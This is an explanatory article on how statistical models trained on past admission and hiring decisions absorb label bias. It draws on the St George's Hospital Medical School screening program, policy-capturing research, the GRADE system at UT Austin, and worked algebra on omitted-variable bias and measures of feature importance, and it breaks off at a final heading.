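# Learning feature importance from historically biased decisions: what past admission and hiring choices reveal about the true criteria

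## The problem: past decisions as a stand-in for merit

Universities and employers that choose among many applicants build up a large record of decisions, to which an analyst can fit a statistical model. The model gives each fact about a candidate, such as an exam grade or a year of relevant work, a number called a weight. People often take these weights to show what matters in a candidate, which is safe only if the selectors judged well. If the selectors unfairly favoured some groups, the weights reflect both that unfairness and the legitimate criteria, and the record does not separate the two.

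### St George's Hospital Medical School

An early and well-documented case comes from St George's Hospital Medical School in London. In the 1970s, assessors there rejected about three-quarters of applicants on their written forms, before the interview stage. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean and one of the assessors, found the reading slow and thought a computer could do it. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he studied how he and his colleagues screened the forms and wrote a program to mimic them, hoping also to remove inconsistencies between assessors. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a British Medical Journal editorial reproduced in full in the AI Incident Database, adds that he kept modifying the program until, by 1979, its output had a 90 to 95 per cent correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the program did all of the first screening.

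The national application form did not ask about race, so the school inferred it from surname and place of birth, and the program used the result in its score. Joe Collier, then a senior lecturer at the school, has described discovering this in November 1986, when he passed an office where an administrator was entering applications and asked the administrator to enter the same candidate twice. The candidate scored 19 as "male/Caucasian" and 37 as "female/non Caucasian". Lower scores were better, and the administrator explained that the first version would get an interview and the second would not. Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that then enforced Britain's Race Relations Act.

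In 1988 the Commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination in its admissions. Women and applicants from racial minorities were less likely to get an interview, whatever their academic record. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have been denied an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. The school interviewed only about 500 applicants a year, so 60 is equivalent to roughly one interview in eight.

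Lowry and Macpherson don't say how many points the penalties were worth. IEEE Spectrum reports that a non-European name could take 15 points off an applicant's score and that women lost three points on average. Together these make 18 points, which is the difference between Collier's two scores. On the scale Collier saw, the program must have added penalty points rather than subtracting marks as IEEE Spectrum describes, but the effect on the candidate is the same.

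The problem could not be seen from the make-up of the student body. About 12 per cent of students at St George's had non-European names, against 5 per cent at Westminster Medical School. Younge (1995), in *Figure it out*, explains that many of the non-Caucasian students at St George's had used good grades to get in through clearing, the late round in which British universities fill their remaining places after exam results are out. Clearing accounted for 37 per cent of the school's non-Caucasian entrants, compared with 11 per cent of its Caucasian entrants.

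The figure of 90 to 95 per cent is weaker evidence than the school's administrators thought when they took it as proof that the program could replace the panel. The accounts disagree about what it measures. Lowry and Macpherson call it a correlation, while IEEE Spectrum describes agreement in 90 to 95 per cent of cases, which is a different statistic. If it was agreement on whom to interview, a program that rejected every applicant would have agreed with the panel about 75 per cent of the time. The remaining disagreement, 5 to 10 per cent, would cover 100 to 200 applicants a year, more than the 60 who may have missed an interview because of the penalties. A program could therefore have reached the same figure with or without the penalties, so the figure alone does not show that the panel had marked people down by the same amount.

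When an internal review noticed the program's rules on name and birthplace, Franglen answered that he had derived them from data on earlier admissions. His answer is the stronger evidence for Lowry and Macpherson's conclusion that the program was "merely reflecting that already in the system". The 1979 test compared the program with the panel, so it could not show whether the panel had chosen well.

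### Features, labels and weights

Four quantities are enough to state the general problem. The notation follows Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, a study of admissions to a master's programme in public policy. X is the features, the recorded facts about a candidate that a model can use. G is the candidate's group, such as sex or ethnic origin. Y is true quality, meaning whatever the selection exists to judge. At a medical school, this might be promise as a student and later as a doctor. Usually nobody observes Y directly, so the analyst trains the model on a proxy label, Y', which is the recorded past decision or score.

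At St George's, the panel's gradings were Y', and X included the academic details on the form, along with surname and place of birth. Surname and place of birth were group proxies, features that help a model predict a candidate's group, G, even when nobody has recorded it.

A small invented example shows what a weight is. Suppose a school has scored its past applicants out of 100, and an analyst has two features for each of them: an exam grade A, from 0 to 10, and years of relevant work E. To fit a linear model, the analyst looks for the three numbers (a starting value and two weights) that bring the predicted scores closest to the recorded ones, usually by making the sum of the squared misses as small as possible. Say the result is

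predicted Y' = 20 + 5A + 2E.

For an applicant with a grade of 8 and three years of work, the model predicts a score of 20 + 40 + 6 = 66. With a grade of 9 and the same three years, it predicts 71. The difference of 5 is the weight on the grade. A feature's weight is the change in the predicted score when that feature increases by one unit and the model's other features stay fixed.

A feature with a larger weight is not necessarily more important, because weights depend on units. If the analyst counts work in months instead of years, the weight on work drops from 2 to about 0.17, though nothing about the panel has changed. "Held fixed" covers only the features in the model; anything else the assessors noticed on the form can still vary. The formula predicts Y', the score the panel recorded, and does not include Y.

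How much this last point matters depends on how Y' differs from Y. Assessors get tired, or read a strong form straight after a stronger one, and give a score a few points too high or too low. If these errors are unrelated to the candidate's features or group, they are random and tend to cancel. If a typical error is 6 points, the average over 100 candidates will be off by about 0.6, and over 10,000 candidates by about 0.06. Franglen's hope of removing inconsistency was reasonable for this kind of error, because a model fitted to many assessors' scores averages out their individual errors and may well be more consistent than any one assessor.

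Label bias is a systematic gap between the proxy label and true quality, so it does not average out over many records. Suppose the panel in the example had taken 15 points off everyone with a foreign name, and the analyst adds a third feature, G, equal to 1 for those candidates and 0 for the rest. The fitted formula becomes 20 + 5A + 2E − 15G. Ten times as many records would make the estimate of the 15-point penalty more precise, but no smaller. Once the school uses the formula, every later applicant with a foreign name loses the same 15 points, whereas variation between assessors might have let a few through.

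Isley and colleagues put both kinds of error into one equation. In slightly simplified form, a man's recorded score is Y + b + e and a woman's is Y − b + e, where Y is the applicant's true quality, b is the size of the bias, and e is random error that averages zero. Averaging over many applicants removes e, but a gap of 2b remains between men and women of equal quality. To study the effects, they took the real scores of 1,112 applications, treated them as Y, and added the bias themselves. They concede that the real scores may already contain some noise or bias, but they needed a fixed reference point and no better one is available for admissions.

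Label bias can arise even when no assessor is prejudiced. Isley and colleagues cite a medical algorithm that predicted patients' future health care spending as a proxy for how much care they would need. White patients spend more, on average, than Black patients who are equally sick, so even accurate spending records can understate the needs of Black patients.

The remaining term, "legitimate feature", means a fact about a candidate that the institution may properly count, such as grades or relevant experience. Predictive power alone does not make a feature legitimate. Lowry and Macpherson discuss how an appointments committee might treat a foreign name as a hint about language, because doctors need good English and some doctors from overseas lack it. They call this an inefficient way of excluding people with poor English and argue for better language tests. The legitimate feature here is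 command of English, and a name is at most a rough guide to it. At St George's, the name was not even a rough guide, since everyone who applied on the national form would have had a good command of English.

Whether a criterion is legitimate is a judgement about what the place or job is for and what it is fair to count. That judgement cannot come from a regression, and reasonable people will disagree about it. Isley and colleagues observe that there is no consensus on which factors admissions should reward. For example, they say the weight given to leadership experience depends on context.

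### Why institutions use past decisions at all

Despite these problems, people train models on old decisions mainly because the obvious alternative, training on Y itself, is rarely available. Past decisions are also convenient, since they exist for every applicant, including those rejected, and are free to collect. They provide some evidence of merit too, because experienced assessors presumably know something about who will do well.

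One obstacle is that true quality is ill-defined. A medical school might mean final examination marks or skill with patients twenty years later, and the two might rank applicants differently. Employers have the same difficulty defining "success" in a job. Using a panel's score avoids the question, because the assessors have already reduced their judgment of each applicant to one number without having to say what it measures.

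The other obstacle, which remains even if everyone agrees on a measure, is that an institution sees how people perform only if it lets them in. Statisticians call this difficulty selective labels. St George's had 150 places for roughly 2,000 applicants, so it could never learn how more than nine in ten of them would have done there. If the program wrongly refused someone an interview, the school had no exam marks for that person that could expose the mistake. Clearing was a partial, accidental exception, because it probably let in some people whom the first screening had turned away.

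### Three questions about importance

An analyst who reports that grades were "the most important factor" in a model of past decisions could mean that the deciders relied most on grades, that they meant to, or that they should have. Data on past decisions are direct evidence only about the first.

Records of past decisions can be very informative about that first question, how selectors behaved. *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups*, a study of 6,901 people who applied to the 28 medical schools of the United Kingdom in 1990, found that applicants from ethnic minorities were 1.46 times less likely to be accepted, after allowing for educational and some other differences. It also found that a European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did. If the gap had come from some other difference between white and non-white applicants, one would expect ethnic origin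 to predict acceptance at least as well as surname. The result therefore suggests that selectors were reacting to the names, and the study infers direct discrimination.

Intentions are harder to determine. The 15 points in the St George's program would be the same whether the assessors had disliked foreign names on principle or had never noticed their own habit. What the staff knew is also in dispute. According to Younge, the school said it did not know that the program contained a racial element. Collier recalls that a junior administrator had raised the matter internally in 1984 and that a manager told him to keep it confidential. He also recalls confronting Franglen, who replied, "It used to be worse."

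Selectors who flatly deny being biased may be sincere. The sociologist John Wrench, writing in Goulbourne and Lewis-Meeks's *Access of ethnic minorities to higher education in Britain* (1993), argues that professionals who would call themselves unbiased can still make serious misjudgements, and that bias is harder to identify in human thinking than in a computer program. To learn what selectors meant to do, a researcher would have to read written policies and guidance, or ask the selectors, and then compare the answers with the weights learned from their decisions.

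People usually want a model to answer the third question, which requires both evidence about Y and a view about what is legitimate. Resits illustrate this. Paul Taylor, in the same volume, notes that many British universities valued A-levels, the school-leaving exams, less highly if a candidate had needed a second attempt, which they took as a sign of weak ability. Taylor thinks resits may equally reflect poor schooling, and could be seen as a sign of determination. The choice of interpretation affects some groups more than others. Among applicants for 1990, 4.7 per cent of white candidates had taken more than two resits, compared with over 15 per cent of Black, Indian, Pakistani and Bangladeshi candidates. A model fitted to those universities' decisions would presumably put a negative weight on resits, which would be a fair description of how admissions tutors treated them. Whether the tutors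 were right depends on how students with resits go on to perform, and on whether a university should hold a poor school against the people who went there.

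## What a model of past decisions measures

Psychologists have long fitted models to people's decisions to describe how those people judge, a method called policy capturing. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), traces the idea to 1923, when Henry Wallace, later Vice-President of the United States, suggested using linear models to find out what corn judges were looking for.

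### Policy capturing

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) sets out the procedure. The analyst first codes each piece of information the judge sees as a number. For an applicant, these might be a grade average, a test score and a rating of the applicant's university. The judge then rates many cases, or the analyst takes old ratings from the files. The analyst regresses the ratings on the coded features, using the same least-squares fit as in the earlier example of exam grades and years of work. The resulting weights are the judge's "policy". The analyst does not need to know how any candidate turned out.

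King, Bruce and Gilligan, in *The Science of Political Science Graduate Admissions* (1993), studied admissions to Harvard's Department of Government, which then accepted 40 to 50 of its 600 to 700 applicants a year. They coded each applicant's undergraduate grades, quantitative score on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE, the standard American test for graduate applicants), ratings on the recommendation forms and the competitiveness of the undergraduate college. They regressed the committee's scores, which ran from 1 to 14, on these features. To avoid fitting the quirks of a single year, they chose the model using one entering class and tested it on another. The weights were similar for both classes, and all were sizeable. They withhold the numbers to keep the process confidential, but the agreement between the two years is good evidence that the committee had a steady policy.

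A formula can reproduce someone's ratings without resembling how that person reached them. For example, a committee member may have looked for a reason to reject each file and stopped at the first one she found, without ever adding anything up. Goldberg thought it "probably somewhat inappropriate" to use linear models to explain how clinicians combine information, even though ten years of research had found that simple linear equations predicted judges' ratings about as well as the judges' own consistency allowed.

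Records of past decisions also make it hard to estimate how much weight each criterion received. Applicants with high grades tend to have high test scores, so the analyst sees few who are high on one and low on the other. Experimenters can invent candidates whose grades and scores vary independently, but an analyst using past records is limited to the people who applied.

### Why the model can be more accurate than the judge

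Goldberg's main claim is that a model of a judge can predict outcomes better than the judge. He writes that a human judge "has his days", and the resulting random errors can only reduce accuracy. A formula gives the same file the same score every time. But a linear formula loses any useful nonlinear judgments, such as noticing that a poor first year mattered less because the later years were excellent.

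Psychologists weigh this gain against this loss with the lens model equation. In the notation of Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, it reads

rₐ = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²).

Here rₐ is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between the judgements and the real outcomes. Rₛ is how closely a linear formula can predict the judgements, and Rₑ is how closely the best linear formula can predict the outcomes. G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions, so it is high when the judge's weights rank people much as the best weights would. C is the correlation between the judge's departures from his own formula and the part of the outcomes that the best formula misses, so it is positive if the judge's exceptions tend to be good ones.

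If the analyst replaces the judge with a model of the judge's decisions, Rₛ becomes 1 and the term with C disappears, which leaves an accuracy of G·Rₑ. The model is therefore more accurate than the judge whenever G·Rₑ·(1 − Rₛ) is larger than the lost C term, which happens when the judge's departures from the model are mostly noise.

To test this, Goldberg reanalysed the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists who had each rated how likely 861 psychiatric patients were to be psychotic rather than neurotic, using only 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. He compared their ratings with the patients' actual diagnoses. Averaged over the judges, G was 0.68, Rₑ was 0.46, Rₛ was 0.77 and C was 0.08, so the linear part of the equation comes to about 0.24 and the leftover part to about 0.05. The judges' average accuracy was 0.28 and that of their models was 0.31. The gain was small, but 86 per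 cent of the models were more accurate than the psychologists they were based on. When Goldberg fitted each model to a tenth of the patients and compared it with the judge on the rest, the model was still more accurate 72 per cent of the time.

Averaging several people's ratings also removes noise, and in Goldberg's data it worked better than modelling. The mean rating of all 29 psychologists had an accuracy of 0.35, compared with 0.33 for a model of that mean. A committee that averages many readers' scores therefore has less to gain from a model than a single judge does.

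Neither method corrects an error that the judges share. Goldberg quotes Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser's warning that if judges share misconceptions about some piece of information and weight it improperly, a model of them will weight it improperly too. The 15-point penalty on foreign names in the earlier example is an error of this kind, and if the name is among the features, the penalty even makes the panel easier to predict.

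### Dawes and the random weights

Robyn Dawes of the University of Oregon applied the same comparison to admissions in a study published in 1971 and described again in 1979. It covered 111 students who entered the university's graduate programme in psychology between 1964 and 1967. In 1969 the faculty rated them on a scale from 1 (dropped out in academic difficulty) to 5 (outstanding). The model's features were GRE score, undergraduate grade average and the selectivity of the undergraduate college.

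The admissions committee's original ratings correlated 0.19 with the later faculty ratings, and a model of the committee correlated 0.25. A regression fitted directly to the faculty ratings reached 0.38 on students not used in the fit. The best result, 0.48, came from putting the three features on a common scale and adding them with equal weights.

The committee's correlation of 0.19 is less reliable than the other figures. Because the committee changed its rating scale from year to year, Dawes could use only 23 of the 111 students. With so few, sampling error alone means the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.24 to 0.56. All the students had also passed the committee's selection, which narrows the differences between them. King and colleagues point out that the better a committee chooses, the worse GRE scores will seem to predict success among those it admits, and the same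 must hold for the committee's own ratings.

In 1971 Dawes explained the success of such models much as Goldberg had, arguing that selectors follow valid principles but follow them poorly, and that the model extracts the principles. He then had an assistant try random weights with only their direction fixed, so that a higher grade always counted in the applicant's favour. In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, Dawes (1972) quotes his earlier explanation and adds, "I was wrong." Averaged over 10,000 sets, the random weights did about as well as the weights taken from experts, and sometimes much better. The figures below, from Dawes (1979), are correlations with the outcome for five sets of judgements.

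| What the judges predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression on the outcome, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Illinois students' grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
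| Values assigned to drawn ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

Dawes's explanation is that once every feature's weight has the correct sign, very different weights produce similar rankings. Suppose one panel scores applicants by X + 2Y and another by 2X + Y. The panels disagree about which feature matters more, but their scores correlate at 0.80 if X and Y are uncorrelated. If X and Y correlate at 0.5, as two academic measures easily could, the correlation between the panels' scores rises to 0.93.

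Later work supports the result in hiring. Yu and Kuncel used records on 847 candidates for management jobs, whom psychologists had rated on seven dimensions and then overall. Random weights, held constant across candidates, reliably predicted later job performance better than the experts' overall ratings. In two of the three samples, the experts' accuracy fell within the range produced by drawing new random weights for each candidate. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) pooled many studies and confirmed that models of judges generally outperform the judges. Dawes changed the explanation for this well-established advantage. Much of it comes from consistency, which any fixed set of sensible weights would supply.

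If random weights can predict as well as an expert's, good prediction cannot show that the expert's weights are right or fair. A panel might judge true quality perfectly, except that it takes 15 points off one candidate in twenty because of their names. If quality has a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 10 points, and the penalised candidates are as good as the rest, the panel's scores still correlate 0.95 with true quality. Hardly any validation study would reveal a problem, although the penalty would ruin most of those candidates' chances.

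In the Harvard study, King and colleagues also found that the committee's score predicted students' later grades, and that none of the coded features improved the prediction once they knew the score. This seems to conflict with Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), whose *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* reports that the part of human judgement a linear model leaves out is consistently unrelated to accuracy. The Harvard committee read letters and personal statements, which King and colleagues could not fully code, and it apparently learned something from them. It also averaged several readers' scores. The evidence covers only the course grades of admitted students, and readers cannot check its strength without published figures. But if the finding is sound, the weights on the coded features omit some of what made the committee's scores predictive.

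### Measures of importance

An analyst who has a fitted model still has to get from the weights to a statement like "grades mattered most". There are several ways to do it, and they can disagree even when the model is exactly right. Take another invented school, where the panel's scores follow

predicted Y' = 5A + 2E + 0.05T,

with A an exam grade from 0 to 10, E years of work, and T an admission test marked from 200 to 800. Among the applicants, the standard deviation is 0.8 for grades, 1.5 for years of work and 100 for test marks. Grades and test marks correlate at 0.9, and work experience is unrelated to both.

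The raw weight is the number in the formula. The standardised weight is that number times the feature's standard deviation, or the points gained by moving a typical distance within this pool of applicants.

Other measures are based on how well the model predicts. For permutation importance, the analyst shuffles one column, so that each applicant gets somebody else's grade, and sees how much worse the unchanged formula performs. The analyst can also remove the column, refit the formula and measure the loss. The Shapley value is named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley and adapts his method of dividing a team's winnings. The analyst adds the features one at a time in every possible order, notes how much each one improves the fit when it is added, and averages over the orders.

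The table below shows the results for the invented school. Its last three rows are in squared points, and the three features together explain 86 squared points.

| Measure | Grade (A) | Work (E) | Test (T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weight | 5 | 2 | 0.05 |
| Standardised weight | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Added error after shuffling | 32 | 18 | 50 |
| Loss after removing and refitting | 3.0 | 9.0 | 4.8 |
| Shapley value | 37.6 | 9.0 | 39.4 |

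The grade has the largest raw weight and the test the smallest, but only because one mark on the test is a small step. Standardising the features puts the test above the grade, and shuffling gives the same order. When the analyst removes one column at a time and refits the formula, work experience moves from last place to first. Grades and test marks carry nearly the same information, so if either is removed, the refitted formula puts more weight on the other and predicts almost as well. No other column can replace work experience in this way. The Shapley value averages a feature's contribution over the orders in which the features can be added. The grade explains 72.3 squared points if it is added before the test and only 3.0 if it is added after, which averages to 37.6.

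The right measure depends on what the analyst wants to know. An applicant deciding between another year of work and a higher exam grade needs the raw weights. An administrator considering whether to drop the test needs the loss after refitting. That loss would be poor evidence that the panel cared most about work experience, since the panel plainly relied much more on academic record.

In real data the weights are also estimates, and correlation makes them less certain. If grades and test marks have a correlation of 0.9, the analyst needs about five times as many applicants to estimate their separate weights as precisely as if they were uncorrelated. An analyst can therefore be sure that academic record counted but have little idea which part of it did.

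### Cut-offs and features that barely vary

A linear model gives every extra point on a measure the same weight, whereas selectors often only want a candidate to be good enough. Van Busum and Fang (2024), in *Bias Analysis of AI Models for Undergraduate Student Admissions*, offer a rare chance to compare a fitted model with a stated rule of this kind. They studied direct admission to the School of Science at a large urban university in the United States. Until the university made test scores optional, applicants with a test score below 1080 or a grade average below 3.0 could not be admitted directly. They fitted a linear classifier, which separates admitted from rejected applicants with a single weighted sum, to about 11,600 applicants from that period. It classified 88 per cent of them correctly.

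Permutation importance was 0.283 for test scores and 0.055 for grade average, and Van Busum and Fang conclude that grades played only a minor role. But under the rule, an applicant had to meet both cut-offs. Suppose that of 1,000 applicants, 550 meet both, 350 miss only the test score cut-off, 50 miss only the grade cut-off and 50 miss both. Someone who predicted the decisions from test scores alone would get 50 wrong, and someone who used grades alone would get 350 wrong. The rule treats the two requirements identically, so the difference in importance comes entirely from how many applicants miss each cut-off.

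Van Busum and Fang also list gender and being the first in one's family to attend university among the variables with "prominent roles in admissions decisions". The importance of the "female" feature was 0.048, almost as high as that of grades, although the stated rule mentions neither gender nor family background. Staff may have used discretion in ways that favoured some applicants, since the university turned down some who met both thresholds, for reasons such as incomplete applications or disciplinary concerns. But the method alone could also produce this figure. One weighted sum cannot reproduce two separate cut-offs, so the model may give weight to other features that happen to correlate with its errors. The model also has separate columns for "male" and "female", and shuffling only one of them creates applicants recorded as both or neither, a kind of applicant the model was never fitted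 to. A better test would compare men and women with the same scores and grades.

A feature's importance also depends on which other features the model includes. When Van Busum and Fang pooled all 19,500 applicants from both periods and left out test scores, the importance of grades was 0.248, more than four times as high as in the test-required group. Grades did count for more once tests were optional, which explains part of the increase. But the university had used test scores for well over half of the pooled applicants, and for them grades partly stood in for the scores the model left out.

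How a feature is coded can change a conclusion. Dawes describes a study in which 43 loan officers predicted which firms would go bankrupt, and 77 per cent of them did better than the models of their own judgments. Goldberg later rescaled the financial ratios, many of which had a few extreme values, and found that 72 per cent of the models then did better than the officers.

A feature that hardly varies will look unimportant however much the selectors care about it. Dawes and colleagues report that at Oregon, a formula could have ruled out 55 per cent of the applicants the committee rejected without ruling out anyone it accepted. The department adopted the formula as a first screen and later told prospective applicants which scores were too low to be worth an application fee. If people with those scores stop applying, the next few years' files will contain few low scores, and scores will tend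 to look less important in a model fitted to those files, even if the department's standard hasn't changed.

The same arithmetic can hide discrimination. Suppose the invented school takes 15 points off candidates from one group. If half the applicants belong to that group, the standardised weight on group is 7.5, larger than that of any other feature. If only one applicant in fifty belongs to it, the weight is about 2.1, smaller than that of any other feature, even though each candidate in the group still loses 15 points.

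### GRADE

In 2013, the computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin used a model of its own past admissions decisions. In *GRADE*, Waters and Miikkulainen (2013) describe training the model on 1,467 applications to the department's PhD programme from 2009 to 2012, each labelled by whether the committee had admitted the applicant. They coded each application into 427 features, and the fitted model gave only 58 of them a nonzero weight.

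The zeros come from regularisation, which adds a penalty for large weights to the usual measure of error. With hundreds of features and not many applicants, this stops the model from fitting accidents in the data. It also changes how the weights should be read, especially when features overlap. Suppose two features on the same scale are almost identical, and their weights should add up to 8. Weights of 8 and 0 predict about as well as 4 and 4. Ridge regression penalises squared weights, so it favours the even split, because 16 + 16 is less than 64. GRADE used the lasso, which penalises absolute size, so the penalty is 8 either way. In practice, the feature that predicts very slightly better then tends to get most or all of the weight, and the other's weight can drop to zero. Both methods also shrink weights towards zero in general.

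Waters and Miikkulainen don't publish numerical weights, but they list the most predictive features. A high undergraduate grade average helped, while an average of B+ or lower or a quantitative GRE score below the 80th percentile made admission very unlikely. A high verbal score helped only alongside a high quantitative one. Because they coded grades and scores in bands, the model could pick up thresholds that a single linear weight would blur. Recommendation letters with words like "research" and "award" predicted admission, and letters with "class" and "programming" predicted rejection.

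The model gave graduate grades a weight of zero, but we can't use it to tell why. The committee may have ignored them, the grades may have added little information beyond undergraduate grades and the name of the last university, or too few applicants may have had any.

Some of the weights clearly do not measure an applicant's quality. Applicants in machine learning and robotics were less likely to get in, which Waters and Miikkulainen attribute to the large number of well-qualified people applying in those areas. This matches the department's stated practice of judging mainly on quality but adjusting for how many students each research area needed. One of the highest-weighted features was the past success rate of applicants from the same university. If the committee had underrated a university's graduates for years, that underrating entered the model through both the labels and this feature.

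Waters and Miikkulainen also tried adding gender, ethnicity and national origin to the model. All three received zero weight, which they took to indicate that the department admitted people on academic merit, but zero weights are not enough to establish that. Inside Higher Ed reported in December 2020 that critics thought other features, such as the name of a women's college or the wording of a letter, could carry the same information. Lasso regression also tends to drop features that improve overall prediction only slightly, so it could give group membership zero weight even if the department penalized a small group. Even without these problems, the result would show only that group membership didn't improve predictions based on the other features, some of which might themselves have been unfair.

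GRADE's accuracy does little to settle this question. In 2013 it predicted 87.1 per cent of the committee's decisions correctly, but predicting "reject" every time would have been correct for 84.4 per cent. The system was most useful for finding applicants who had almost no chance. Reviewers checked its score on the strongest and weakest files and read only the middle ones in full, which Waters and Miikkulainen estimate cut reviewing time by 74 per cent. They expected GRADE to improve as each season added data. But from 2013 the reviewers had seen GRADE's scores before deciding, so a model retrained on those decisions would learn partly from GRADE's own earlier output. Its agreement with the committee could then rise even if the committee's choices did not improve.

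The department stopped using GRADE in 2020, but accounts of why differ. On 1 December, after people criticized GRADE on Twitter and during a talk by its creators, the department tweeted that it knew such systems could encode bias and had phased GRADE out for that reason, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. A university spokesperson told Inside Higher Ed that changes in the data and software had made the system too difficult to maintain. According to a correction in the Texas Standard, the department had already stopped using it in early 2020, so that criticism cannot have been the cause, although earlier worries about bias may have contributed. Manish Raghavan, a computer scientist then at Cornell University, told Inside Higher Ed he was surprised that nobody seemed to have audited the system, for instance by checking how its scores differed between demographic groups.

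## When one group was favoured across the board

The simplest kind of label bias is a fixed bonus. Suppose a panel judges every applicant's true quality correctly, apart from random error, and then adds the same number of points to every man's score. A model fitted to these scores without sex as an input will usually give the wrong weights to grades, work experience and other features, even though the panel judged those features correctly. Some short algebra shows how far off the weights will be.

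### The group-advantage identity

The recorded score is Y' = Y + B, where Y is true quality and B is the bias. The bias averages βₘ for men and β_f for women, and the difference, βₘ − β_f, is the group advantage. In the version described earlier, where men gain b points and women lose b, the advantage is 2b.

For an applicant with features X, a well-fitted model predicts the average recorded score of all applicants who share those features. That average is their average true quality plus their average bias. Suppose a proportion π(X) of them are men. Then the average bias is π(X)·βₘ + [1 − π(X)]·β_f, and rearranging gives

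fitted score = unbiased score + β_f + (βₘ − β_f)·π(X).

The unbiased score is what the same model would predict if the analyst could fit it to true quality. Isley and colleagues derive this identity as a step towards their Proposition 2, which is about how much a model's score moves when only the signs of gender on a form change.

The term β_f is the same for everybody, so it cannot affect the ranking, but the last term can. If the advantage is 3 points, applicants whose features belong to a man 80 per cent of the time get 2.4 extra points, and those whose features belong to a man 20 per cent of the time get 0.6. The extra points do not depend on the applicant's actual sex, so a woman in the first group also gets 2.4.

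The derivation assumes that the bias depends only on group. The bonus may vary at random from one man to the next, but among men it must be independent of the features. The assumption fails if, for example, assessors were more generous to men with weak grades or favoured only men from certain schools.

In a linear model the identity applies to each weight separately. Least squares has the convenient property that fitting a sum of two labels gives the sum of the two fits, so the weights fitted to Y + B are those for Y plus those for B. This gives

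fitted weight = unbiased weight + group advantage × weight in a regression that predicts being a man.

The regression at the end uses the same features and a label of 1 for men and 0 for women. Isley and colleagues prove an almost identical result for ridge regression. Random forests, which average many decision trees, follow the identity less closely because their predictions don't add up in this way.

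### An example with public service

Isley and colleagues mention public service as a criterion that could be undervalued. If women do more of it than men, scores biased against women may give it too little weight.

Half of a school's applicants are women. Public service scores have a variance of 1 within each sex and average 0.5 for women and −0.5 for men. Each point of service adds one point to true quality, so its true weight is 1. The panel gives every man a fixed bonus, and the analyst leaves sex out of the model.

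The fitted weight depends on the slope from a regression of sex on service, which is their covariance divided by the variance of service. Men average one point less than women and the groups are equal in size, so the covariance is ½ × ½ × (−1) = −0.25. The variance of service among all applicants is 1.25, which is 1 within each sex plus 0.25 from the gap between the averages. The slope is therefore −0.25/1.25 = −0.2, and the fitted weight on service is 1 − 0.2 × the male advantage.

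An advantage of 3 points cuts the weight to 0.4, and an advantage of 5 cuts it to 0. An analyst seeing the second result would report that the panel ignored public service, although the panel had given every applicant full credit for it. A still larger advantage makes the weight negative, so service appears to count against applicants.

Suppose applicants also take an admission test with a variance of 1 and a true weight of 1. If men and women do equally well on it and it is unrelated to service, it doesn't help predict sex, so its learned weight stays at 1 however large the bonus. But if test scores and service have a correlation of 0.5 within each sex, the learned weight rises above 1, even if men and women have the same average score. An applicant with zero service has done more than the average man but less than the average woman. Among applicants with zero service, the men therefore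 tend to have higher test scores than the women, so the test helps predict sex.

| Male advantage (points) | Service, test unrelated to it | Test, unrelated to service | Service, test correlated with it | Test, correlated with service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.125 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.375 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | −0.25 | 1.625 |

These are large bonuses, and men's and women's average service differs a good deal in the example. If the difference were only 0.2 points, a 3-point advantage would cut the weight on service to about 0.85.

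A more flexible model does not avoid the problem. If service follows a normal distribution within each sex, the probability that an applicant with service S is a man is 1/(1 + eˢ). With a 5-point advantage for men, and with service as the only feature, applicants with service of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 have average recorded scores of about 2.4, 2.7, 2.5, 2.3 and 2.6. More than nine-tenths of applicants fall in that range, and across it the recorded scores are almost unrelated to service. The linear model therefore describes the recorded scores fairly well, but those scores are a poor guide to true quality.

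### Deleting the group column

Institutions often respond to worries about bias by deleting the group column before they fit a model. The computer scientist Indrė Žliobaitė works out the effect on the other weights in *Omitted variable bias* (2015), using an example in which hourly wages depend on education and, because of prejudice, on race. If the analyst leaves race out, the weight on education becomes

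true weight + effect of race × Cov(education, race)/Var(education).

The same calculation gives 1 + 3 × (−0.25)/1.25 = 0.4 for public service. In the wage example, the error is in the opposite direction. If Black workers have less education on average, the model overestimates the value of education and predicts wages that are too low for people with little education. Collecting more records does not remove the error, which disappears only if there was no discrimination or if education is unrelated to race.

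Žliobaitė concludes that deleting the column is "likely to amplify discrimination". Whether it does depends on the comparison. In the public service example with a 3-point advantage, a model that includes sex, used as fitted, scores every woman 3 points lower than a man with the same service. Without the sex column, women's predicted scores average 0.4 points more than men's when they should average 1 point more, so deletion reduces the average penalty by four-fifths, from 3 points to 0.6.

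But deleting sex has also changed who is penalised. A man with a lot of public service now gets too little credit for it, and a woman with very little loses too few points. Deletion also protects women less when the remaining features predict sex better. In a linear model, the average penalty that remains is the advantage multiplied by the share of the variation in group membership that the features explain. Service explains only a fifth of that variation, but with features that predict sex almost perfectly, nearly all of the 3 points would return. Deleting sex is the wrong step for someone who wants to know what the panel valued, because the weight on service was correct while sex was in the model.

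### Fitting with group, then holding it constant

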